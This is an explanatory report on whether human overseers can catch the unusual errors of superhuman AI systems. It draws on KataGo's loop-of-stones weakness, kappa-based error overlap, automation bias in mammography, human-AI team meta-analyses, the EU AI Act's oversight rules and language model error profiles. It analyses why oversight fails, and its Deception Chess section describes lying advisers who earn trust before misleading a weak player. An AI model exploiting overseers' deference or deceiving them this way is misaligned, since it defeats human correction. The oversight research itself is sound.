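A handicap measures the gap more directly, because it shows how large a head start the best human needs. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with two extra stones and much more time. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose these conditions to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

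Shin Jin-seo resigned the first game against KataGo after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*), then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. His two-stone handicap was worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报, while *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026) puts his lead at the start of the third game at 18.5. He therefore gave back roughly 7 points in the third game and 12 to 14 in the second. He made nearly 150 moves in the second game, so his net loss was less than a tenth of a point per move. Against an engine this strong, that was almost enough to lose a game he had begun with a 99 per cent chance of winning.

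The match reports mention no loop attack and describe conventional play. In the second game, Shin Jin-seo opened with the Flying Dagger, a long corner sequence that was once a weak point of KataGo's. It settles a large part of the board early and leaves the engine less room to catch up. The third game was mostly a contest over territory without fierce fighting. The match gives a fair idea of the gap in ordinary play, though three games are too few for a precise estimate, and with equal time Shin would presumably have needed a larger handicap.

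Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten KataGo without a handicap, by attacking loops of stones, before Shin Jin-seo defeated it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* nevertheless calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully describes his second game, played with a two-stone handicap, as the first official win by a professional.

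羊城晚报 also describes how KataGo's reputation affected play. A professional may suspect a mistake when a human opponent starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, but assumes that KataGo has an answer ready and tends to avoid the fight. This is sensible in ordinary positions, but KataGo has no answer when it leaves a doomed loop undefended.

### The two error profiles compared

The table compares these results with the engine errors described earlier. The figures come from different games and conditions, so they indicate how the errors differ but not exactly by how much.

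| | Human experts | Strong engines |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Large errors on 4.4% of moves in contested professional Go games | 2.1% for tournament programs of mixed strength |
| Severity | Shin Jin-seo's small losses added up to about 7 to 14 points in each game he won | Usually slight, but one misjudged loop turned a winning game into a loss by 83.5 points |
| Confidence | Not measured directly; players take longer over moves they get wrong | Often above 99% until just before a loop falls |
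| Link to difficulty | Strong: in chess endings, difficulty predicts errors better than skill or time | Uneven: some errors occur in positions that an amateur finds easy |
| Repeatability | The same positions trouble different players, but a person can adjust after a loss | A frozen network keeps losing to the same attack |
| More time | Little benefit beyond ten seconds in three-minute chess; longer games not covered | More search removes many errors but not all, and sometimes makes a choice worse |
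| Learning from a few examples | Most people grasp the loop problem once someone explains it, in Wu's experience | KataGo needed many training games, and new loop variants still beat it |

The evidence about people is weakest in the rows on confidence and learning. Thinking time is only a rough sign of doubt, because a player can think for a long time and end up certain. Nobody appears to have taught people and networks the same unfamiliar Go shape and counted how many examples each needed.

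For an overseer, the most important fact about human errors is that they mostly occur in positions that are hard by an objective measure. People also often slow down when they are about to make a mistake. Someone checking a colleague's work can therefore concentrate on hard cases and hesitant decisions, but checking KataGo this way would miss its loop errors.

### Measuring error overlap

Error rates alone do not show whether two players fail on the same positions. A professional who errs on 4.4 per cent of moves might catch all of an engine's errors or none of them. Error overlap compares how often the two are wrong together with what chance would give, and Cohen's kappa is a standard way to express it:

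$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of positions on which both players are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from their error rates if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 0 when errors coincide as often as chance predicts, positive when they coincide more often and negative when less often.

In an invented test of 1,000 positions, a human errs on 200 and an engine on 50. If the errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of positions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 per cent, so the expected agreement would be 0.77. The table shows the results for different numbers of shared errors.

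| | 30 shared errors | 10 shared errors | 2 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 780 | 760 | 752 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the human right | 20 | 40 | 48 |
| Only the engine right | 170 | 190 | 198 |
| Observed agreement | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.754 |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0 | −0.07 |

If an engine makes 50 mistakes and a human would make 30 of the same ones, the human could correct at most 20 of them. If they shared only two, the human could correct up to 48, although neither player would be any stronger. So errors unlike human ones can, in principle, be easier for people to catch.

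The human is still four times as likely as the engine to be wrong. With only two shared errors, exactly one of the two players is right on 246 positions, and the engine is right on 198 of them. A person who always insisted on their own move would make 200 errors instead of the engine's 50. Low overlap raises the number of errors that a person could catch, but the person has to recognise when their own move is the right one. These figures don't show whether people who are right overrule the engine.

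Kappa is also easy to misread because its range depends on the error rates. In this example, $s$ shared errors give a kappa of $(2s-20)/230$, which can only range from −0.09 to 0.35. An engine that almost never errs will have a kappa close to 0 with any human, even if the human shares every one of its mistakes. For oversight, the share of the engine's errors on which the human is right is often more useful. That share is 40 per cent with 30 shared errors and 96 per cent with two.

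Second, kappa can be positive even when the human and the engine fail for different reasons. Suppose all the errors fall in the same 250 hard positions, where the human fails 80 per cent of the time and the engine 20 per cent. If their errors within those positions are unrelated, they share 250 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 40 errors, which gives a kappa of 0.26. The human is then right on only ten of the engine's 50 mistakes. Difficulty strongly affected human chess players' errors, so some overlap of this kind seems likely wherever the same positions are hard for engines too.

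Nobody appears to have published kappa for expert humans and strong engines on the same chess or Go positions. We cannot calculate it from the error rates that Cerioli and colleagues reported, because the professionals and the programs played different games. Chess endings would be the natural place to measure it, since the tablebase gives the right answer and thousands of people have faced the most common positions. But engines may err too seldom in them. Haque and colleagues found that Leela, with a short search, erred in about one of every 29,000 four-piece positions. At that rate, it would misplay only about 11 of the 320,000 common positions that Anderson and colleagues used for their prediction test. Six-piece endings are harder, so the true number might be larger, but the sample would still have to be enormous or include positions chosen to be hard for engines.

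Without such a measurement, the known cases give only a rough picture of the overlap. It should be low on cyclic groups in Go, because an amateur who looks at the right part of the board nearly always avoids the engine's blunder. It should be higher on chess fortresses that have not yet been built, which both grandmasters and engines have failed to foresee. Any single figure for Go or chess would depend heavily on how many positions of each kind the test contained.

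### Errors beyond any human

Low overlap stops being useful in positions that no human can judge. Suppose that 45 of the engine's 50 errors in the invented test fall in such positions. The human also gets these wrong, so the two share at least 45 errors, kappa is at least 0.30, and the human can correct at most five of the engine's errors. An alien error can therefore add to the overlap. Even if the engine went wrong for a reason that would never occur to a person and chose a different move from the human's, the position still counts as agreement in kappa because both are wrong.

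What a human can judge depends on time and tools, as the corridor endgames and problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron* illustrate. An overseer with a week and a solver can catch errors that the same person would miss during a game.

Kappa also becomes unreliable beyond solved positions. Computing it requires knowing the right answer, and in unsolved positions that means trusting another engine, which may share the first engine's error and so hide it. A low kappa from solved positions is therefore no evidence that people could catch the engine's errors in harder ones.

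Repairs also move the remaining errors towards this boundary, because developers can repair only the blunders that somebody has noticed, as Wu did with the loops. In the example with two shared errors, suppose the developers repaired all 48 mistakes that the human could see. The engine would then make only two errors in 1,000 positions, but the human would be wrong on both and could no longer correct anything on this test.

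## When a person notices an error and overrules a machine that is usually right

A person who would have judged a position better than the engine can still let the engine's error pass. To stop it, an overseer has to look at the right part of the board, judge it correctly, trust that judgement over the engine's, and step in while there is still time. The chance of a catch is the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

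$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{look})\cdot P(\text{judge}\mid\text{look})\cdot P(\text{trust}\mid\text{look, judge})\cdot P(\text{act}\mid\text{look, judge, trust})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person succeeds at each of the four steps 80 per cent of the time. They would catch 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of the errors. If they trusted their own judgement over the engine's only one time in 20, they would catch 2.6 per cent. Even if they then judged the board perfectly, they would catch only 3.2 per cent.

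A loop error in Go is easy for a person to judge, but hard to notice and overrule in time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is close to 100%, which gives an overseer no reason to check the position. An overseer who does check has to trust their own reading over that estimate and act several moves before the capture.

### Why deferring is usually sensible

Whether an overseer trusts their own judgement over the engine's depends on how often the engine errs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it errs once in 1,000 moves, and that an overseer checks every move and flags 90 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the good moves. In 100,000 moves, the engine makes 100 errors. The overseer flags 90 of these and 9,990 good moves, so a flag is right about 0.9 per cent of the time. An overseer who knows this will usually defer to the engine and so let the rare alien error through.

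In general, if the engine errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ and the overseer flags a share $h$ of its errors and a share $f$ of its good moves, then

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\varepsilon h}{\varepsilon h+(1-\varepsilon)f}$$

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 positions contain a loop whose safety is in doubt, and that the engine errs in half of those 100. The same overseer's flag is right 90 per cent of the time in these positions. The table also includes a far more skilled overseer, who flags 99 per cent of errors and only 1 per cent of good moves but knows nothing about loops.

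| Overseer | Errors flagged | Good moves flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, checks every move | 90 of 100 | 9,990 of 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Highly skilled, checks every move | 99 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 9% |
| Ordinary, checks only loop positions | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% |

Knowing the class of error matters more than general skill when an overseer has to decide whether to trust a flag. But someone who checks only loops misses the 50 errors that don't involve loops.

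Across all moves, the ordinary overseer raises 111 false alarms for every error flagged, so overruling the engine on every flag is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 111 times as much harm as a needless veto. A difference that large is possible in Go. An engine makes about 125 moves in a long game, and this overseer would needlessly replace about 12 of them. If the overseer is as strong a player as Shin Jin-seo, these replacements might lose a few points, whereas losing a ring can lose the whole game. An amateur's replacements could easily lose the game too.

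The engine faces dangerous loops in nearly every game against an opponent who knows the trick. An overseer who recognises such an opponent should trust the engine less from the start.

The assumed 90 per cent detection rate is probably too high, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, makes this point about breast screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 0.4 per cent of the women screened in North America have breast cancer, which is four times the imaginary engine's error rate.

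### Advice from players who may lie

Volunteers on LessWrong have tested whether a weak chess player can tell good advice from bad when the advisers are much stronger, in a game called Deception Chess. GreaterWrong's *Chess*, an index of posts on the subject, dates the proposal to October 2023. The game was meant to test whether people could safely take advice from AI systems that might be deceiving them. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three players who are stronger still. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player does not know which is which.

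In the first game, the player had a strength of roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, and the advisers, one honest and the others lying, were at about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a chess program that the organiser put at 1200 to 1300. The player won, but afterwards was 70 per cent confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to earn trust. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move and a liar argued for a quieter move, which turned out to be best. Later, the honest adviser proposed sacrificing a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but this looked suspicious to everyone else.

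The second player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. At move 22, a lying adviser suggested capturing a rook while the player's queen was under attack. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group was running out of time, so the player took the rook at once and lost the queen, then the game. The player said afterwards that the adviser who suggested the capture was certainly a liar. If the player already thought so at move 22, they had spotted the bad advice but, under time pressure, followed it anyway.

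The organiser thought the liars gained an advantage because the gap in skill was wider. The advisers could not usefully discuss lines of more than one or two moves with a beginner, so they argued about general strategy, where a false argument is harder to refute. The organiser stopped after these two games, which differed in the players, the opponent and the gap in skill, so they illustrate how each step can fail but not how often it does.

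Larger experiments also found that honesty does not guarantee influence. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) set an honest adviser against a strategic one, who lied when it was advantageous. According to their analysis, lying helps when people are ignoring the adviser. The strategic adviser swayed more participants than the honest one, including pairs who could talk to each other and groups that decided by majority.

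Unlike a dishonest adviser's errors, a game engine's errors are not designed to look plausible to a person. When KataGo fails to defend a threatened ring of stones, the mistake looks strange to anyone watching the ring. But a person overseeing a single engine has no honest adviser who might object.

### Human-engine teams in chess

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like during the game, so a person decides at every move whether to follow an engine. In June 2005, when four players were left in a large online tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won four days later. They were rated 1685 and 1398 and used four engines on three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS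 wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a grandmaster who also had computers and a partner rated above 2600.

Cramton and Stephen must have used their engines well, because their own chess skill cannot explain the result when some of their opponents were about 1,000 points stronger. Running several engines may have helped the pair decide where to look, because positions on which the engines disagree deserve more thought.

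Engines playing alone soon became serious rivals. Nickel, in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that an engine running on 32 processors outperformed the experienced human players in the qualifier for the sixth tournament. But it finished only sixth in the final, according to Nickel (2007) in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master and expert on the French Defence.

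People playing freestyle chess with engines chose the best move more often than engines alone, but their average error was not clearly smaller. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, a much later engine, to grade 850 performances by freestyle players and 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 best performances when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by average error. Many of the engines' best performances came from matches with longer thinking times, which may account for part of this.

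Correspondence chess shows how the human contribution has since shrunk. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), the winner of the 32nd world championship, describes how players could once overrule them. In one game, engines of the time rated castling highest, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that the opponent could hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards played a new rook move instead and reached a winning endgame. The engines' error was much like those with fortresses, and Edwards had the knowledge to recognise it and plenty of time to check.

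Newer engines have largely closed such gaps. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game of that final, Edwards manoeuvred behind fixed pawns for dozens of moves, but the rest of the plan would have run into the fifty-move rule, and the game ended in a draw. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records that players had finished 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final by August 2026, and that all of those games were draws.

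A run of draws shows that neither player is finding winning moves that the other's engine misses. The players may still contribute something, because both have engines and good play from both sides probably leads to a draw anyway. They also aren't overruling their engines so badly that they lose. They have days to think and can see the engine's reply to any idea, so they can check a veto before they commit to it.

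### Human-AI teams outside games

Experiments in other fields compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The effect measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

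Teams of people and machines did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When the person was the stronger partner, the team did better than either alone ($g = 0.46$), but when the machine was stronger, the team did worse than the machine alone ($g = -0.54$).

The machine was 73 per cent accurate on two tasks in one of the experiments, and the same kind of participants used the same interface for both.

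| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When classifying birds, the participants removed at least 17 percentage points of the machine's 27 per cent error rate. They were little better than chance on their own at judging hotel reviews, and there they added a net four points to the error rate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine, but this is a hypothesis because the meta-analysis does not measure trust separately from skill.

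Alien errors are an unusual case of this pattern. KataGo is far stronger than an amateur at Go overall but worse at judging certain loops of stones. For a team of the two, those positions could resemble the bird task, even though the game as a whole resembles the hotel reviews. The amateur would need to know which positions these were.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) expresses the same requirement mathematically. It models two parties who each give an answer and a confidence score. In the model, the benefit of combining their answers depends on how much their errors coincide (which kappa also measures) and how well each party's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. KataGo's confidence is a poor guide on loops, so a rule that followed the more confident party would choose the engine's answer exactly when it was wrong.

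Newer evidence from generative AI, such as chatbots, shows much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the 2024 review. Teams of people and AI again outperformed people alone ($g = 0.53$) but did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$), although the second figure comes from the 171 results that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations.

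Machines often fail on examples unlike those in their training, but this alone evidently does not give their human partners an advantage. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which human-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone on such examples in any of three difficult tasks. People also need to be good at the cases in question, as they are with loops.

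People can also overrule a machine too readily. A 2024 trial, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

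### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

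| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. The radiologists' experience made a visible difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the best group got more than half of those ratings wrong.

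These figures probably do not carry over directly to clinics. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, and it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than the example engine that errs once in 1,000 moves. The comparison also lacks a round of unaided reading, so part of the gap could be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder.

A later experiment did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

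The eye tracking suggests that readers searched slightly less, with 0.44 fixations a second on the missed cancers compared with 0.47 before. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, attributes the misses to this reduced searching. But a 6 per cent drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and assumed it was harmless because the AI had not flagged it, which would be an error of judgement or misplaced trust.

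The order of the rounds allows another explanation. When the AI marked a healthy breast as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these women with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it. If readers had simply followed the tool, this rate should have fallen. Everyone read without AI first, so readers may have become less willing to recall any patient by the second round, which would both lower sensitivity and raise correct clearances. Or they may have been reassured by low suspicion scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case in which the tool marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

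The same change in attention can help when the tool is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI on 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They spent more time on the regions the AI marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is a good use of time for most cancers, but it draws attention away from any that the AI has missed.

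Other recent experiments also planted errors, and their results differ in size but agree in direction:

- In a Milan study, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports.
- Among 223 healthcare professionals in a simulation, wrong advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below the level without any advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.
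- In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70 per cent did. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from AI mistakes. A general warning that AI makes mistakes belongs in the first row of the table of overseers because it does not identify which answers to suspect.

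Pesapane advises forming a reading before opening the AI's output. As a similar safeguard, the system that Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested with 70 clinicians has the clinician and the AI first assess the case independently. An overseer who has already committed to an answer at least notices the disagreement. Whether to give way then depends, again, on base rates. To help with this, Pesapane also suggests that radiologists record every disagreement with the tool, so that after a year they can see from the record where it fails on their own patients.

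### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
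- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities correspond fairly well to the four steps. Monitoring helps a person look, interpretation helps them judge, and the powers to override and stop let them act. The trusting step gets the weakest support, because awareness of automation bias does not help an overseer identify which outputs to distrust. Information about a system's limits could help if it described specific classes of error, such as "the engine misjudges groups that form a loop", rather than just average accuracy.

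For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently rejected 90 per cent of wrong matches and 10 per cent of right ones, the two checks together would let through only 1 per cent of wrong matches but would block 19 per cent of right ones. Two people who look at the same persuasive output are unlikely to be fully independent, so more wrong matches would pass in practice.

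None of these requirements applies yet. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delays to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The regulation also softens a separate duty on training, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

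It is unclear how to establish that oversight works. A chapter by Melanie Fink, described by Universiteit Leiden (2026), groups the requirements under the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. Fink warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests of whether overseers catch errors, which take more resources and must be adapted to each setting. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment every radiologist was free to reject the suggestions, and most of the wrong ones still led to wrong ratings.

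### Does a human veto help or add errors?

The argument against a veto is strongest where the machine is much better than the person. In most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, people made the final decision, and when the machine was stronger, their decisions made the results worse than the machine's alone. The mammography studies suggest that people also tend to defer to the machine when it is wrong. If people veto good outputs and accept bad ones, the veto does harm, and it can also make others feel safe because someone has checked.

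We can learn little about rare alien errors from those averages, though. The studies in the 2024 meta-analysis estimated accuracy from 15 to 500 images. A machine that errs once in 1,000 cases would usually make no errors even in the largest of these studies, so the experiments measure how well people handle frequent errors. They also tend to count every error equally, whereas a veto in Go could be worthwhile if it lost a few points in most games but saved one game from collapse.

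Whether a veto helps therefore depends mainly on whether the overseer can tell in advance where the machine is weak. An overseer who can may leave ordinary positions to the engine and take over those where it is known to be weak. Otherwise, the overseer should seldom overrule a much stronger engine, except perhaps when a mistaken veto would do little harm and there is time to check. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams that divided the work between person and machine came closer to the better partner's performance or exceeded it more often, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in experiments, since the studies differed in many other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

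An overseer who rejects a machine's output also needs a replacement for it, unless stopping is safe. A Go player has to make a move, so an overseer who sees that the ring is in danger must still find the move that saves it. This is easier in Pelrine's loops because the saving moves are often simple. In corridor endgames, someone might rightly suspect the engine's move and then choose another losing one.

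People take longer to learn where a machine is weak when they must wait to find out whether it was right. A record of disagreements is useful only once somebody knows who was right, which in Go takes until the end of the game. Taib and colleagues used laboratory results or three years of follow-up to establish which mammograms in their study showed cancer.

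## Whether language models fail in ways people do not expect

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ from game engines in ways that could make their errors easier or harder for people to catch. They learn mainly from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. For much of their work, such as a legal summary or a business plan, no solver or final score shows the right answer. They are also superhuman at only some tasks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Yet several leading models fail when shown a picture and asked how many of the coffee mugs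 in front have no steam rising from them.

### What people expected of earlier models

People can usually guess where other people will go wrong. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and people make more mistakes when they are tired and often admit when they don't know something. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that language models' mistakes don't follow these patterns. They say a model's mistakes are spread evenly across topics, and that it is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Many institutional checks, such as rotating casino dealers before they tire, would do little to prevent such mistakes. The essay gives examples rather than measurements, but other researchers have measured much of what it describes.

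*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. Each question's difficulty was based on people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it. Models did worse on the questions that people expected to be hard, so human judgement of difficulty was a useful guide. But hardly any questions were so easy that the models stopped failing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It also almost never declined to answer. Early models often produced text that nobody could take for an answer, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers.

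Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge the models' answers. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which the models made few errors and people caught most of them, because anyone can check such answers quickly. On harder questions, people recognised the difficulty but still accepted many wrong answers. The error rates are out of date because none of the models used the long step-by-step reasoning of current systems. Most participants were also not experts, so the results are weak evidence of how a specialist would have done.

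A person who overestimates a model may also give it unsuitable tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this with a survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant guessed how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the guess. The survey collected 18,972 such responses.

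If $h(x)$ is the share of a model's work that consists of question $x$, and $t(x)$ is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the accuracy that users experience is

$$\sum_x h(x)\,t(x)$$

People choose $h$ based on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose users work out the first model's limits and ask it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. They see that the second model can do multivariable calculus and assume it can do all mathematics, so they ask it 100 questions of each kind, and it gets 200 out of 300 right. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but a third of the answers its users get are wrong.

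The survey suggested that when mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have chosen for them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident. Those models are now obsolete, but the problem could arise with any model whose success on one question doesn't predict success on others the way a person's would. Researchers often call such abilities jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues in economic terms that high average quality is of limited use to people who cannot tell which of a model's answers to rely on.

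### Easy questions that current models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, can check these older findings on models from late 2026. It has 136 simple questions and three close variants of each, such as the same counting task with a different picture. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five strong models had failed it in four tries and at least three out of four people had solved it, so the test shows what kinds of easy question models fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

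Even here, the best models were more accurate than the average participant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time across all questions and variants. People working alone with pen and paper, typically for about a minute per question, were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the 136 original questions. If a person redid the questions to check the model's answers, disagreements would often be due to the person's mistakes.

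Across 19 kinds of question, however, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the kinds people did worst on, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the hardest tasks for the models and among the easiest for people. The correlation is only a rough measure, because the human scores cover 315 candidate questions and the model scores cover only the 136 that were kept. The question writers also aimed for questions that are easy for people and hard for models, which would exaggerate the contrast.

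These results conflict with Schneier and Sanders's claim that models' mistakes don't cluster by topic, since nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Within a topic, however, the mistakes were hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one of them and got the others right every time. An overseer could learn to distrust a model's counting in pictures, but would have little idea which pictures it would miscount.

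Schneier and Sanders were more accurate about confidence. Of the wrong answers, 39 per cent from Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives, compared with 14 per cent from Google's and 7 per cent from OpenAI's. An AI judge labelled these answers, and a second judge found somewhat lower rates but the same order. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so doubt may be no more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Either way, an overseer who checked only the doubtful answers would miss most of the errors.

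The gap between people and models was much larger on some visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent on 85 items, many of which involve scanning an image and counting shapes or regions. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6 per cent. OpenAI has released several stronger models since that test in July.

In some fields, human judgement of difficulty still helps predict where models will fail. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts had rated the prediction as easier and more feasible. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern within each of their tasks. For example, sums with more carrying are harder for both people and models. The pattern does not hold across different skills, such as deduction and counting mugs, because a model can be good at the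 one people find harder and still be bad at the other.

As tasks get longer, success rates also fall differently for models and people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) divides the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time by the length it completes half the time, measuring length as the time a person would need. If an error that causes failure were equally likely in every minute of work, this ratio would be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$. It is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. Human success rates therefore start to fall early but then fall slowly.

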